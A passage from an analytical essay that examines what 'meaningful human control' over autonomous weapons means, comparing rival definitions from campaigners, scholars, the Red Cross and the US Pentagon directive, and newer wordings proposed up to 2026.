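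Supporters of the phrase still face two difficulties. First, the existence of some clear cases does not show that there are many where they are needed. Endicott warns that people sometimes have to choose among options that are all borderline. The weapons that states argue about may all be borderline, because no government defends the weapon with the red light and few designers would propose it. Second, a case is clear only under a particular reading of the phrase. State Z could say that the weapon with the red light was under human control all along, provided that its programmers had done their work properly.

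### Is the phrase essentially contested?

If State Z gave that answer, it might be confused about the phrase, or it might be defending a rival view of what control is. Gallie tried to separate confusion from genuine contest. He set seven conditions:

1. The concept is appraisive, meaning that it credits something with a valued achievement.
2. The achievement is internally complex, although people value it as a whole.
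3. People can describe its worth in rival ways, by ranking its parts in different orders of importance.
4. It is "open", meaning that new circumstances can change it considerably and nobody can predict how.
5. Each party knows that others contest its use, has some appreciation of their criteria, and uses the concept both to attack and to defend.
6. The concept derives from an original exemplar whose authority all the parties accept.
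7. It is plausible that continued competition between the parties sustains or develops the exemplar's achievement as well as possible.

The first five conditions define an essentially contested concept. Gallie added the other two to rule out cases in which people argue over one word but use it for two separate concepts. He illustrated the difference with an imaginary bowling championship without points or judges. One team values speed and another values direction, and each claims to play the game best. The claim makes sense because all the teams learned the game by imitating the same admired players. Without that common model, they might be playing different games with the same name.

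"Meaningful human control" meets the first four conditions fairly easily. Calling control meaningful expresses approval of it. It has several parts, among them information, time to think, the power to intervene and responsibility for the outcome. People rank these parts differently, and campaigners put a person's judgement of the target first while others give priority to the weapon's design and testing. New weapons keep changing what control involves.

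The fifth condition is more doubtful. Supporters of the phrase do contest its use among themselves. Poland, for example, treated it as an open framework, while the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots treated it as a ban. But the United States rejects the phrase rather than claiming to have the best account of it, so it is not taking part in that contest.

In her essay for CERL, Roff argues that the American wording, "appropriate levels of human judgment", means essentially the same thing as "meaningful human control". Her main evidence is that the US Law of War Manual, like Moyes, places the duties of distinction and proportionality on persons, not weapons. If she is right, the two sides are arguing over the same concept under different names.

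Her evidence also suggests an exemplar, the commander who decides on an attack and answers for it under the law of war. All three of Crootof's states could accept this exemplar. State X would stress that such a commander judges the target, State Y that the commander can call off the attack, and State Z that the commander chooses a reliable weapon. The exemplar is loose, but so was the one Gallie accepted for democracy, a long tradition of demands, revolts and reforms directed against inequality.

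The last condition is the hardest to meet. Roff writes that she has seen little clarity come from ten years of debate, and that the tests for meaningful control have become "sliding goal posts". Kakko reports that arguments over terms have stalled the talks. But the debate has also led even Russia to list its means of control. Gallie wondered whether rivalry over the word "democracy" would develop the democratic tradition or simply inflame existing conflicts. He accepted that his defence of a contested concept fails if the rivalry frustrates the activity in question.

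"Meaningful human control" is therefore only partly an essentially contested concept. It fits Gallie's account fairly well among those who accept the phrase, but in the wider dispute with the United States it fits only if Roff is right. Much of the disagreement comes from ordinary ambiguity, which governments could clear up by stating who must control what. Calling the concept essentially contested does not excuse them from doing so.

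But people who understand each other completely can still disagree about human control because their values differ, and each side can have good reasons. Kakko imagines a human operator and a machine that both make the right choice ninety-nine times out of a hundred. He admits that accuracy alone would make it difficult to argue against using the machine, but he still wants a human operator because someone must answer for the hundredth case. A government that cares only about the number of mistakes has no reason to agree. Crootof would reject any definition that increased human control but put soldiers and civilians in more danger.

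### What would cure each fault

Stipulating one meaning removes an ambiguity. A treaty clause could require the commander who orders an attack to control that attack, and State Z could then no longer claim to comply by pointing to its programmers alone. State Z might refuse to sign, but the other states would know which requirement it had rejected.

A threshold reduces vagueness. If states required at least sixty seconds to review each target, fifty seconds would clearly be too short. But the other factors would remain as vague as before, and even exact numbers leave gaps. Endicott cites an Ontario regulation that forbids people to take a bullfrog unless its tibia is at least five centimetres long. The rule is precise, but it does not settle whether someone may take a frog with one tibia above the limit and one below. A sixty-second rule would raise similar questions, such as whether the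 clock starts when the system finds the target or when the operator first sees it.

Neither remedy ends a contest over values. A stipulated meaning adopts one side's view, and the other side can still object that the treaty has the wrong idea of control. Legislatures can settle such a dispute by vote, but the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons decide by consensus. Waldron (2016), in *Clarity, Thoughtfulness, and the Rule of Law*, adds that evaluative terms work best in law when there is good reason to expect that people who apply them to themselves will agree with the officials and judges who apply them later. A superior can impose a single understanding on designers and commanders within one army, but there is much less reason to expect rival armies to agree. A contested term is therefore a greater handicap in a treaty than in weapons design.

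The first of the critics' four premises, that the word "meaningful" sets no threshold, is true. The second, that nobody can test a requirement without a threshold, is true only of borderline cases, though these may include most of the weapons in dispute. The third, that an untestable requirement cannot guide anyone, therefore applies at most to those cases. The fourth, that further specification cannot help, is false for ambiguity and largely false for vagueness. It holds only for the dispute over the purpose of human control, and governments that disagree about that purpose may still accept the same limit on a weapon's search area.

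## What the rival definitions require

Campaigners, lawyers, philosophers, defence analysts and the Red Cross have tried to define what "meaningful human control" requires and of whom, mostly between 2014 and 2021. Crootof warned that lists of factors replace one imprecise term with others. How much this matters depends on whether the lists lead to different conclusions about the same weapon.

### Full awareness or enough information

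The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts who want limits on military robots, gave diplomats three minimum conditions in May 2014:

- Whoever commands or carries out the attack needs "full contextual and situational awareness" of the place under attack, and must be in a position to notice and respond to anything that has changed since the planning.
- That person must take an active mental part in the attack, with enough time to consider what the target is, whether attacking it is necessary and appropriate, and what harm might follow, including by accident.
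- There must be a way to suspend or abort the attack quickly.

These conditions apply to the person who launches a particular attack. They affect designers indirectly, because nobody could meet them with a weapon that has no abort function.

The committee's chair, Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, based the conditions on psychology. People reason in two ways, one fast and automatic and the other slow and deliberate. Automatic reasoning suppresses doubt and ignores evidence that is out of view. An operator who sees a man firing a rifle may take him for a fighter, when a quick look around would show that he is shooting at a wolf that is hunting his goats. Sharkey sorts human control into five levels:

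1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. A program lists targets and a person chooses which to attack.
3. A program selects a target and a person must approve it.
4. A program selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto the attack.
5. A program selects a target and attacks with nobody involved.

Sharkey calls level 1 ideal, accepts level 2 if the operator really deliberates, and calls the other three unacceptable. His case against level 3 relies on an experiment by the engineer Mary Cummings, who tested an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendations were wrong, operators who only had to approve them were significantly less accurate. This is good evidence that approval is a weak check on a computer's errors, but it hardly justifies rejecting every system that works this way. An operator with ten minutes,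 a video and a colleague to consult can do much of what Sharkey wants at level 2.

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, and Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, started from the weapons that armed forces already use. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, objected that commanders have lacked full awareness of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody could ever call back a stone from a sling. If hardly any weapon has ever met a definition, they argued, it sheds little light on what is new about autonomy. They looked at soldiers storming a building, pilots firing at aircraft beyond visual range, ships launching torpedoes and defences against incoming missiles, and found three common components:

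- Operators make "informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons".
- They have enough information to ensure that their action is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context.
- Developers design and test the weapon, and armed forces train its operators, so that people have effective control over its use.

This definition requires less information than the committee's, and that information may be divided among several people. A pilot can rely on the planners who chose the target, with each person responsible for their own part. But the third component adds duties for developers and trainers, whom the committee's conditions do not mention.

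Horowitz and Scharre's method gives no grounds for criticizing current practice if it counts whatever armed forces now do without controversy as meaningful control. In its *Statement to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015), their think tank, CNAS, offered the three components only as a description of control over today's weapons and declined to say whether the concept was useful or necessary.

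### A decision for every attack

In the 2016 background paper for Article 36, Moyes named four elements of control:

- predictable, reliable and transparent technology
- accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, the technology and the context of use
- timely human judgement and action, with the potential for timely intervention
- accountability "to a certain standard"

The elements cover everyone from the manufacturer to the commander, but Moyes links them all to the decision to activate the weapon. Whoever makes that decision should know, for example, which objects will match the target profile and whether the warhead has a wide blast or a narrow effect.

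Moyes's most definite claim concerns space and time. In surroundings of equal complexity, he argued, a larger area and a longer period of operation always mean less control, because people and vehicles come and go and the commander's aims may change. A large patch of sea may still be easier to understand than a small patch of land. Moyes did not say where control is lost. He thought a commander might reasonably treat a group of fighting vehicles in a bounded area as one target, but he left states to answer at what point, as the vehicles spread out, a legal assessment would become unreasonable.

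The same month, Roff and Moyes's *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* arranged nearly identical elements in three layers. Before a war, states exercise control through how they design and buy weapons and train people to use them. During a war, commanders exercise it over attacks. Afterwards, courts and armies exercise it by holding people to account. Roff had suggested modelling this last layer on accountability for the dolphins and other marine mammals that navies use to find mines. An officer who fails to train or care for such an animal properly can be held responsible for dereliction of duty.

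Their account is looser than the committee's in that timely intervention may come from "another system, process, or human", and "timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days. It is stricter in that a person has to make a legal judgement about each attack and order the weapon to proceed. Orders from a senior commander who plans a whole campaign do not count as control over an attack.

In *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic say more about the purpose of control than about its conditions. They use "control" to mean control over the selection and engagement of targets, and argue that people must have it over "individual attacks, not simply overall operations". The two groups argue that this would protect human dignity, help armed forces obey the law and ensure that somebody answers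 for unlawful killing. They doubt that a machine could feel empathy for a potential victim or apply broad principles to an unfamiliar situation, as a person can. They set no minimum for information or time, and they concede that states would have to agree on a clear definition for the concept to be a useful standard. They argue that only a ban on fully autonomous weapons can guarantee human control.

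### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven complained that policy-makers and designers had no detailed theory of what the phrase meant. They built one from "guidance control", which John Fischer and Mark Ravizza had developed in the debate over free will. A person has guidance control over an action if the mechanism that produces it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned this into two conditions for people who act through machines.

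The first condition, tracking, requires a system to be "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". Suppose a commander sends a munition to destroy a lorry because it carries ammunition. If soldiers unload the lorry and refugees climb aboard, the reason for the attack no longer exists. A system that meets this condition would not strike, perhaps because its sensors detect the change or because an operator sees it and intervenes.

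*Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* contrasts tracking with the usual engineering approach, which focuses on how a controller's actions cause a machine's behaviour. Tracking depends on how closely the machine's behaviour follows the controller's reasons and goals. The American system that pulls an aircraft out of a dive would do well on this test, although it takes control away from the pilot.

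The second condition is tracing. What the system does must be "traceable to a proper moral understanding" on the part of at least one person who designs or uses it. If the munition hits the refugees, somebody must have understood what it could do and what they were responsible for. If its designers knew that it could not recognise civilians but did not know where the army would use it, while the commander knew the area but assumed that it could recognise them, nobody had the understanding that tracing requires.

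Anyone applying tracking must first decide whose reasons count. *Many roads lead to Rome and the Artificial Intelligence only shows me one road*, an interview study about doctors and decision software, makes this point for medicine. The decision is harder in war, where the commander's reasons may differ from those of the law of war.

The philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) rejects tracking altogether. He imagines setting his office thermostat to 72 degrees Fahrenheit on a day when he expects a visit from a colleague whose medical condition might make them ill in a cold room. The thermostat cannot take account of the colleague, but Wood says he still has meaningful control over it, and that if he forgets to turn it up, the failure is his. He adds that the law requires people, not weapons, to respond to reasons.

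The thermostat example shows that a person can control a device that doesn't track reasons. But the dispute is about whether such control is meaningful, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could reply that their condition is meant to catch devices that fail to track reasons. Wood's legal objection is stronger. If the weapon alone had to track reasons, the condition would rule out rifles, so it makes sense only if it applies to the weapon and the people around it together.

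### Filling the "empty box"

In 2019, Daniele Amoroso, an international lawyer, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher of science, still considered meaningful human control "little more than an empty box". In *Filling the Empty Box*, they gave the phrase content by asking what a person is there to do, and found three roles. The person must stop a malfunctioning weapon from harming civilians, make it possible to hold someone criminally responsible for a violation, and ensure that a moral agent takes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property. These roles correspond to the law of war, criminal responsibility and human dignity.

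*Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021) abandons the earlier search for a single level of control that suits every weapon. It borrows Sharkey's five levels with small changes and proposes "if-then" rules to choose among them. The "if" part describes what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. One rule might be that if a system only defends against objects, in well-structured surroundings, a supervisor with a veto is enough.

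Levels 1 and 2 are the default. Armed forces could use a lower level of human control only where states had agreed on an exception. Level 3, in which a person approves the machine's choice, could be enough where people had already picked the target during planning, or in deserts and on the high seas where no civilians are present. Level 5 would be incompatible with meaningful human control unless the limits on space and time were so tight that the operator really chose the target.

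Amoroso and Tamburrini answer the American objection that no single level of human involvement suits every case. They accept that claim but still arrive at a binding rule. The drawback is that states would have to negotiate every exception.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also prefers limits that vary with the weapon. In a statement to an expert meeting, it named predictability, human supervision with the ability to intervene, and restrictions on a weapon's tasks, targets, surroundings, time frame and movement. In May 2021 it called for binding rules that would ban autonomous weapons that target people or are unpredictable by design, and limit all others by type of target, area, duration and supervision. Amoroso and Tamburrini welcomed the proposal but objected that it has no default rule. They would forbid whatever states have not expressly agreed to allow.

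### Control through planning

Merel Ekelhof, a Dutch researcher on military targeting, is the main source for the idea that control is spread over the whole planning and execution of an attack. Wood cites her 2019 work for the point that standard procedures, limits on deployment and targeting parameters create complex and sometimes distributed forms of control. Horowitz and Scharre describe a case that fits this idea, in which a pilot flies out to bomb a fixed target that lawyers, staff officers and commanders have already approved. Sensors and computers find the target and guide the bomb. The pilot did not choose the target and may never see it except through sensors, yet it would be odd to say that nobody was in control.

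On this view the duty falls on the armed force as an organisation. The Dutch government took a similar position when it held that commanders exercise meaningful control at the planning stage. Amoroso and Tamburrini call this the "wider loop" approach and reply that it works if planners know where the target is and can map its surroundings. It works badly for targets that appear after launch, because the situation may no longer be the one the planners approved.

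### Four cases

The definitions are easier to compare if each of them has to judge the same four cases:

- Known radar. A crew has located an enemy air-defence radar and checked what is around it. They fire a missile that homes in on the radar's signal. It arrives two minutes later, and nobody can recall it.
- Unread approval. A program recommends targets, and an operator approves every one without reading anything about it.
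- Loitering munition. A munition circles over 20 square kilometres of farmland for two hours and attacks the first vehicle that matches the profile of a missile launcher. Nobody approves the target.
- Rocket defence. A battery detects incoming rockets and shoots them down automatically, while a supervisor watches and can switch it off.

In the table, "yes" means that people have meaningful control or, for the Red Cross, that the weapon would satisfy its 2021 proposal. Nineteen of the 32 verdicts are labeled "inferred" because they are inferences from the wording of the definition. The other 13 are based on statements in the sources about that kind of weapon or arrangement.

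| Definition | Known radar | Unread approval | Loitering munition | Rocket defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arms control committee (Sharkey) | No, because nobody can abort (inferred) | No | No | No |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Yes | No | Depends on what the commander knows (inferred) | Yes |
| Article 36; Roff and Moyes | Yes (inferred) | No | Doubtful (inferred) | Probably yes (inferred) |
| Human Rights Watch and IHRC | Yes (inferred) | No (inferred) | No | No, on the wording (inferred) |
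| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Probably yes (inferred) | Probably no (inferred) | No | Probably yes (inferred) |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Yes | No | No | Yes, if states agree on the exception |
| Red Cross, 2021 | Probably yes (inferred) | No (inferred) | Only with supervision and tight limits (inferred) | Yes (inferred) |
| Ekelhof | Yes (inferred) | Depends on earlier checks (inferred) | Depends on the planning (inferred) | Yes (inferred) |

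The definitions agree most about the cases of the known radar and the unread approval. Only the committee would reject the missile, and only because its definition requires that an attack can be aborted. Horowitz and Scharre accept weapons that nobody can recall, as long as trained operators understand how they behave. Amoroso and Tamburrini place most such munitions at level 1 because the munitions lock on to a target that a person has already selected.

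Nobody clearly accepts an approval given without reading, but two definitions might allow it in some cases. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven let a designer's understanding satisfy tracing, so the system might pass if the program also responded well to the relevant reasons, even though the operator contributed nothing. Ekelhof's approach could excuse the operator if staff had already checked every target. The Red Cross proposal's rules concern weapons that attack without human intervention, so a state could avoid them by saying that an operator who presses "approve" has intervened.

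The definitions differ most on the loitering munition. Horowitz and Scharre would presumably accept it if the commander had good reason to believe that any matching vehicle in the area was a real launcher and that no civilians were nearby. Article 36's approach makes that belief hard to sustain for two hours over 20 square kilometres of farmland.

Amoroso and Tamburrini are firmer, citing the Israeli Harpy NG, which can search for radars for up to nine hours, long enough for the enemy to move a radar next to a school or hospital. They also refuse an exception for one mode of the British Brimstone missile, in which the operator marks out a "kill box" and the missile finds its own targets there, even though the Brimstone cannot loiter and they call it a borderline case. An earlier version that worked only in this mode was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so Britain's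 air force had it modified to let a person select the target by laser.

If the munition's search were limited to one square kilometre and five minutes, it would be much like the sensor-fused shell. Horowitz and Scharre, Article 36 and the Red Cross would probably become more favourable, and Amoroso and Tamburrini might make an exception. Sharkey and Human Rights Watch would still reject it because a program would still be selecting the target. Their definitions give designers a clear rule, whereas the others favour a smaller, shorter search without specifying how small or short it must be.

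### Where the definitions part

The rival definitions differ less on the purpose of control than their vocabularies suggest. Under nearly all of them, control is meant to keep attacks lawful and ensure that somebody is responsible. Human Rights Watch and Amoroso and Tamburrini put special weight on dignity, which changes the verdict mainly when the target is a person. If the loitering munition hunted soldiers instead of launchers, the Red Cross would ban it outright. Amoroso and Tamburrini would require at least a person's approval, even in an empty desert, so that someone could check whether the soldiers were wounded or surrendering. Horowitz and Scharre would still ask whether the operator knew enough to act lawfully.

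A more important difference between the definitions is what humans must control. Human Rights Watch says humans must select and engage targets, which seems to require a decision about each rocket that the battery shoots down. Moyes applies control to an attack, which may include several objects, so one decision might cover a whole salvo. Ekelhof applies it to the targeting process.

The definitions also differ over when people must have control. The committee wants someone to be able to stop the weapon at any point before it strikes. Horowitz and Scharre think that what people know and decide before launch can be enough, and Wood defends this view at length. He describes an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers or farm machinery. Its users can keep it away from building sites, or send it over farmland only at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out on their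 vehicles. Such limits control what the weapon will hit even though nobody watches it, but they depend on the users' knowledge of the area, which goes out of date while the weapon searches.

Sharkey wants control to keep attacks lawful, and so do Horowitz and Scharre, but they reach opposite verdicts on the rocket defence. Some of the disagreement is therefore not about the meaning of "control". Both sides cite two failures in the 2003 Iraq war, when the American Patriot system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 in separate incidents, killing three airmen. Sharkey blames the short time allowed for a veto. Horowitz and Scharre use the incidents to show how a failure can leave no one responsible, but they still count supervised defences as controlled, because people set the rules of engagement, switch the system on and can switch it off. They note that at least 30 countries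 have such systems.

This is largely a factual question about how well people can supervise fast machines. *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a 2018 post on the Red Cross's blog that does not represent its policy, agrees with Sharkey. The Phalanx gun, which defends ships, goes from detection to response within seconds, and an operator can hardly control it once it is active. CCW GGE (2019), a working paper for the Geneva expert group, treats supervision and the ability to deactivate as an "absolute minimum" against unpredictable behaviour but "no panacea". Trials with real operators could show how often supervisors catch mistakes, which better definitions cannot do.

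### Was the phrase ever about physical control?

In her 2024 essay for CERL, Roff argues that others have mistaken "meaningful human control", a phrase about processes and rules, for a demand for physical control. She points out that nobody has ever had such control once a stone has left the sling. In her view, it is illogical and immoral to prefer an unguided mortar to a more accurate autonomous weapon merely because someone fires the mortar by hand.

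The early texts largely support her. Article 36 told diplomats in its *Remarks on autonomous weapons systems at CCW, 13 Nov 2014* (2014) that having a person "in", "on" or "touching" the loop did not mean that human control was adequate. In 2016 Roff and Moyes asked how engineers could design for human control when parts of a system "may operate outside of human physical control", so they clearly did not equate human control with physical control.

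Wood cites her essay, but his criticism is an example of the misreading she has in mind. Article 36, Roff and Moyes, and Human Rights Watch all require control over individual attacks, which he calls a ban in disguise. He argues that if each warhead strike counts as a separate attack, the requirement would forbid even some weapons that are not autonomous. But Moyes and Roff both wrote that one attack may involve several uses of force against several objects, and neither required anyone to watch the weapon throughout. Wood is right that Human Rights Watch's version amounts to a ban, but the group says so openly.

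Roff's 2024 essay is also looser than the 2016 paper she wrote with Moyes. In the essay, she described human control as the structures that people create to manage the conduct of war. She imagined an autonomous combat aircraft that flies to a location, assesses threats, chooses a missile, fires it and returns, and thought it could be "completely permissible" under meaningful human control. Under the 2016 paper, this would depend on whether a person had made a legal judgement about that particular attack. General orders would not be enough, however good the surrounding procedures were.

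Some others who used the phrase meant something different from what she meant. The robot arms control committee asked for a way to stop an attack in progress, a physical power over the weapon. Human Rights Watch and IHRC quoted with approval an African human rights body's view that police using advanced technology "must remain personally in control of the actual delivery or release of force". These groups had not misunderstood Roff and Moyes. The committee published its conditions two years before their paper appeared and was asking for something stricter under the same name.

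## Whether other wordings are clearer

If the word "meaningful" were the problem with "meaningful human control", a better word would fix it. Governments and scholars have proposed several replacements, some of which also drop "control". For each, we can ask the questions the original leaves open: how much human involvement is enough, who has to provide it, what it applies to and when.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

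The most established alternative is American. The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and replaced it with a new version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Under both, designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to the use of force. (A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected.)

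The drafters deliberately set no threshold. In 2024 the United States told the UN Secretary-General that "appropriate" is "a flexible term", and that the right level of human judgement can vary even between functions of a single weapon. The wording also sets no minimum, so a government can call a very low level of judgement appropriate, whereas nobody can sensibly call control meaningful when there is hardly any of it.

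The American wording is more specific about who must exercise judgement, since it names commanders and operators. But it places the duty on designers, who must make that judgement possible, so a weapon could comply even if the commander who launched it gave the attack no thought. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), from the Pentagon's news service, reports that a separate provision requires people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to do so with "appropriate care" and in accordance with the law of war. The word "appropriate" is as flexible there as it is in the wording on judgement.

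### What the rest of the directive supplies

Most of the directive is more precise than its best-known phrase. Developers must verify a weapon's hardware and software and test it under realistic conditions, including against an enemy trying to defeat it. The weapon must finish its engagements within the time and area that its commander and operators intended, or stop or prompt its operators for more input. Its interface must be easy for trained operators to understand, show them the system's status and give them clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The armed services must also establish training, doctrine and tactics for it.

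A test engineer can work with these rules. For the munition that circles over 20 square kilometres of farmland for two hours, looking for missile launchers, the engineer can check that it stays inside the area, stops searching after two hours and shows its operator what it is doing. But the engineer can't use the rules to decide whether 20 square kilometres and two hours are acceptable. The tests measure whether the weapon does what its commander intended, not whether the commander intended something that people can reasonably control.

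Senior Pentagon officials have to consider that question, because they must approve most autonomous weapons twice, before development and again before fielding. Exceptions include supervised defences that protect crewed ships and bases from incoming fire. The officials' decisions could gradually give "appropriate" a clearer meaning, as courts have done with "reasonable". Michael Horowitz, the political scientist who had defined meaningful human control with Paul Scharre, was the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy by 2023. He told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense, so a great deal depends on what the reviewers decide.

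Pentagon officials do not discuss which weapons have gone through the review or will do so, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). A contractor whose design passes may learn something about the standard, but a foreign government does not. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review when the military need is urgent. Congress included a section on notification of waivers in its defence act for fiscal year 2026, according to *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

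Flexible words also need people to interpret them. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes how the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten Pentagon AI projects. Four officials said their projects' requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's six tenets of responsible AI. The division that teaches those tenets had filled three of its ten authorised posts. The tenets come from a 2021 memo, not from Directive 3000.09, and some of the projects were at an early stage, so the survey doesn't measure compliance with the directive. It is still a reason to doubt that a general standard gains a definite meaning just because a large organisation adopts it.

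### A directive under revision

The Pentagon did not change the directive in 2025. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) still gave January 2023 as the date of the latest update. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year.

A week later Senator Ruben Gallego asked the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, whether anyone had properly analysed the risks of such a quick revision. Gallego credited the existing procedures with ensuring that weapons work as intended, operate within geographical limits, allow for termination and withstand enemy manipulation, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). He defended these tests and limits more than the phrase itself.

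In late July, Tan (2026) was still arguing in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for what the update should be. The 90 days ended in early September. A new version could leave the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" unchanged and still change a great deal by relaxing the tests or adding exceptions to the senior review.

How a rule defines autonomous weapons may matter as much as how it describes human control. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. Under a narrower definition, the rules for autonomous weapons might not apply to a program that chose hundreds of buildings for crews to bomb with ordinary munitions.

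Congress may adopt the phrase separately. A Senate draft of the annual defence bill would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the draft does not specify what that judgement would look like, though it would also turn some of the directive's testing protocols into law.

### Judgement without control

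American officials object to the word "control" as well as to "meaningful". They treat control as power over the weapon and judgement as thought about the use of force. In their example, an operator who reflexively approves every strike has control but does not exercise judgement. In 2024 they added that automation can improve judgement, because an operator freed from basic tasks has more time to understand the situation.

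The distinction is real, but the example shows only that control is not enough. Judgement can also fall short, because a commander may study the target and its surroundings, decide carefully and still launch a munition that could drift out of its area and strike something else. Her judgement then has little influence over what the munition hits. Richard Moyes made this point in his 2016 paper for Article 36, writing that some form of control is necessary "to act on the legal judgment that is required".

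The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons avoids the word "control" but evidently depends on it. In *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) studied how American agencies turned their general policy into detailed rules. They distinguish indirect control, which rests on trust in how a system will perform, from direct control, such as an operator's power to override it. The directive relies mostly on indirect control, through design and testing. But it also requires a weapon that cannot complete an engagement as intended to stop or get further input from its operator, which they class as direct control. They used only public documents, and some rules that may describe operators' tasks, such as the rules of engagement, are classified.

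Heather Roff concluded years ago that the two phrases amount to the same thing. In her essay for CERL, she recalls telling diplomats in a December 2016 briefing paper that the two positions could be reconciled. She relied on the shared premise that legal duties bind people, not weapons, and on two ideas from American doctrine. "Positive control" is the assurance that forces will carry out authorised orders, and "negative control" is the prevention of unauthorised use. She thinks the real difficulty is deciding which tasks a commander with authority to use force may delegate.

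If she is right, the American phrase cannot be clearer than "meaningful human control", because neither settles how much people may delegate to machines. She probably goes a little too far, since two phrases can rest on the same legal duties and still permit different weapons. Article 36 wanted a new human decision for every attack, which the directive does not require.

### "Good faith human judgement and care"

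The Geneva expert group met from 2 to 6 March 2026 to discuss a draft that used "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The American delegation rejected "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead (Varella 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, Reaching Critical Will).

The United States seems to have assembled the phrase from its earlier texts. "Judgment" and "care" appear in the directive, and "good faith" appears in draft articles that the United States and several allies had already submitted to the group. Under those articles, anyone who relies on a weapon's autonomous functions must do so in good faith, given the information available at the time, and with due diligence. Whether the reliance is lawful may depend on how well the function should perform, what alternatives exist and how urgent the situation is.

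A commander who launches a weapon into a town knowing that it cannot tell soldiers from civilians is not acting in "good faith", but one who honestly trusts a bad weapon is. The second commander has to be judged on "care", and the phrase doesn't specify how much care is enough. The factors in the draft articles are more useful because a lawyer can at least ask what the test results showed and what else the commander could have used.

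Many delegations called the proposal insufficient to protect civilians or uphold international law. Their objection makes sense, because the phrase clearly does not require anyone to be able to limit or stop the weapon after launch. Some opponents of "human control" also argued that the words do not occur in existing humanitarian law. Pakistan replied that states should ask whether the safeguards can meet present-day challenges rather than whether the words are old.

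In *Human Responsibility Retained* (Lieber Institute, 2026), Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani sympathise with the American wish for flexibility but warn that flexible standards can decay into nominal oversight. Their example is Lavender, an Israeli system that generated tens of thousands of potential human targets in Gaza. Operators often spent about twenty seconds on each target before authorising a strike, and the system had a reported error rate of 10 per cent. Mako and Al-Thani acknowledge that Israeli rules differ from American ones. But an officer could have argued in good faith that twenty seconds was an appropriate level of judgement, given the number of targets.

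### "Mindful" control and "meaningful" command

A month after the Geneva session, Arthur Holland Michel proposed "mindful human control" in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons* (2026). He thinks "meaningful" is too vague and too passive, since an army can install a kill switch that nobody ever touches. A mindful user is present, conscious and undistracted, and notices when tiredness, stress or bias is affecting a decision. Designers could encourage this with an interface that makes users check other sources for nearby civilians before they can approve an attack. After an incident, investigators could ask whether the user was attentive, trusted the AI uncritically or blindly dismissed it.

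This wording is more specific than "meaningful" about who must do what, because it concerns the user's state of mind during the decision. The interface rule is testable too, but that doesn't depend on the wording, since states could write the rule under any heading. Holland Michel calls the bar "measurable" but doesn't propose a measure. An attentive user may also lack information or be unable to stop the weapon. Taken strictly, the standard would exclude ships' defensive guns, because they have to respond within seconds and he writes that nobody can rush a mindful act.

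He concedes that it may be too late to replace the word, and suggests using mindfulness to judge whether control is meaningful. That is a better use for mindfulness, which would then be one component of a definition, much like the robot arms control committee's demand that whoever carries out an attack take an active mental part in it.

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, propose replacing "control" with "command". They draw on Australian military doctrine, in which command covers responsibility, authority, accountability, decision-making and leadership, while control is the narrower task of making sure subordinates carry out orders. They argue that "control" implies machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them. They prefer the model of mission command, in which commanders state the purpose of an operation and the risk they will accept,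 then trust subordinates to decide how to achieve that purpose.

Their phrase identifies the responsible person better than "human" does. But it moves that person's decision from the attack to the mission, and one mission may involve many attacks that no one has considered separately. Moyes feared this in 2016. Mission command also depends on trust in subordinates who understand their orders and can answer for breaking them. When Hepworth and colleagues compared its principles with what machines can do, they marked several of the principles "Yes and No". They wanted a concept that helps armed forces gain an advantage from AI, rather than a clear limit on weapons.

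### A contract on autonomous weapons

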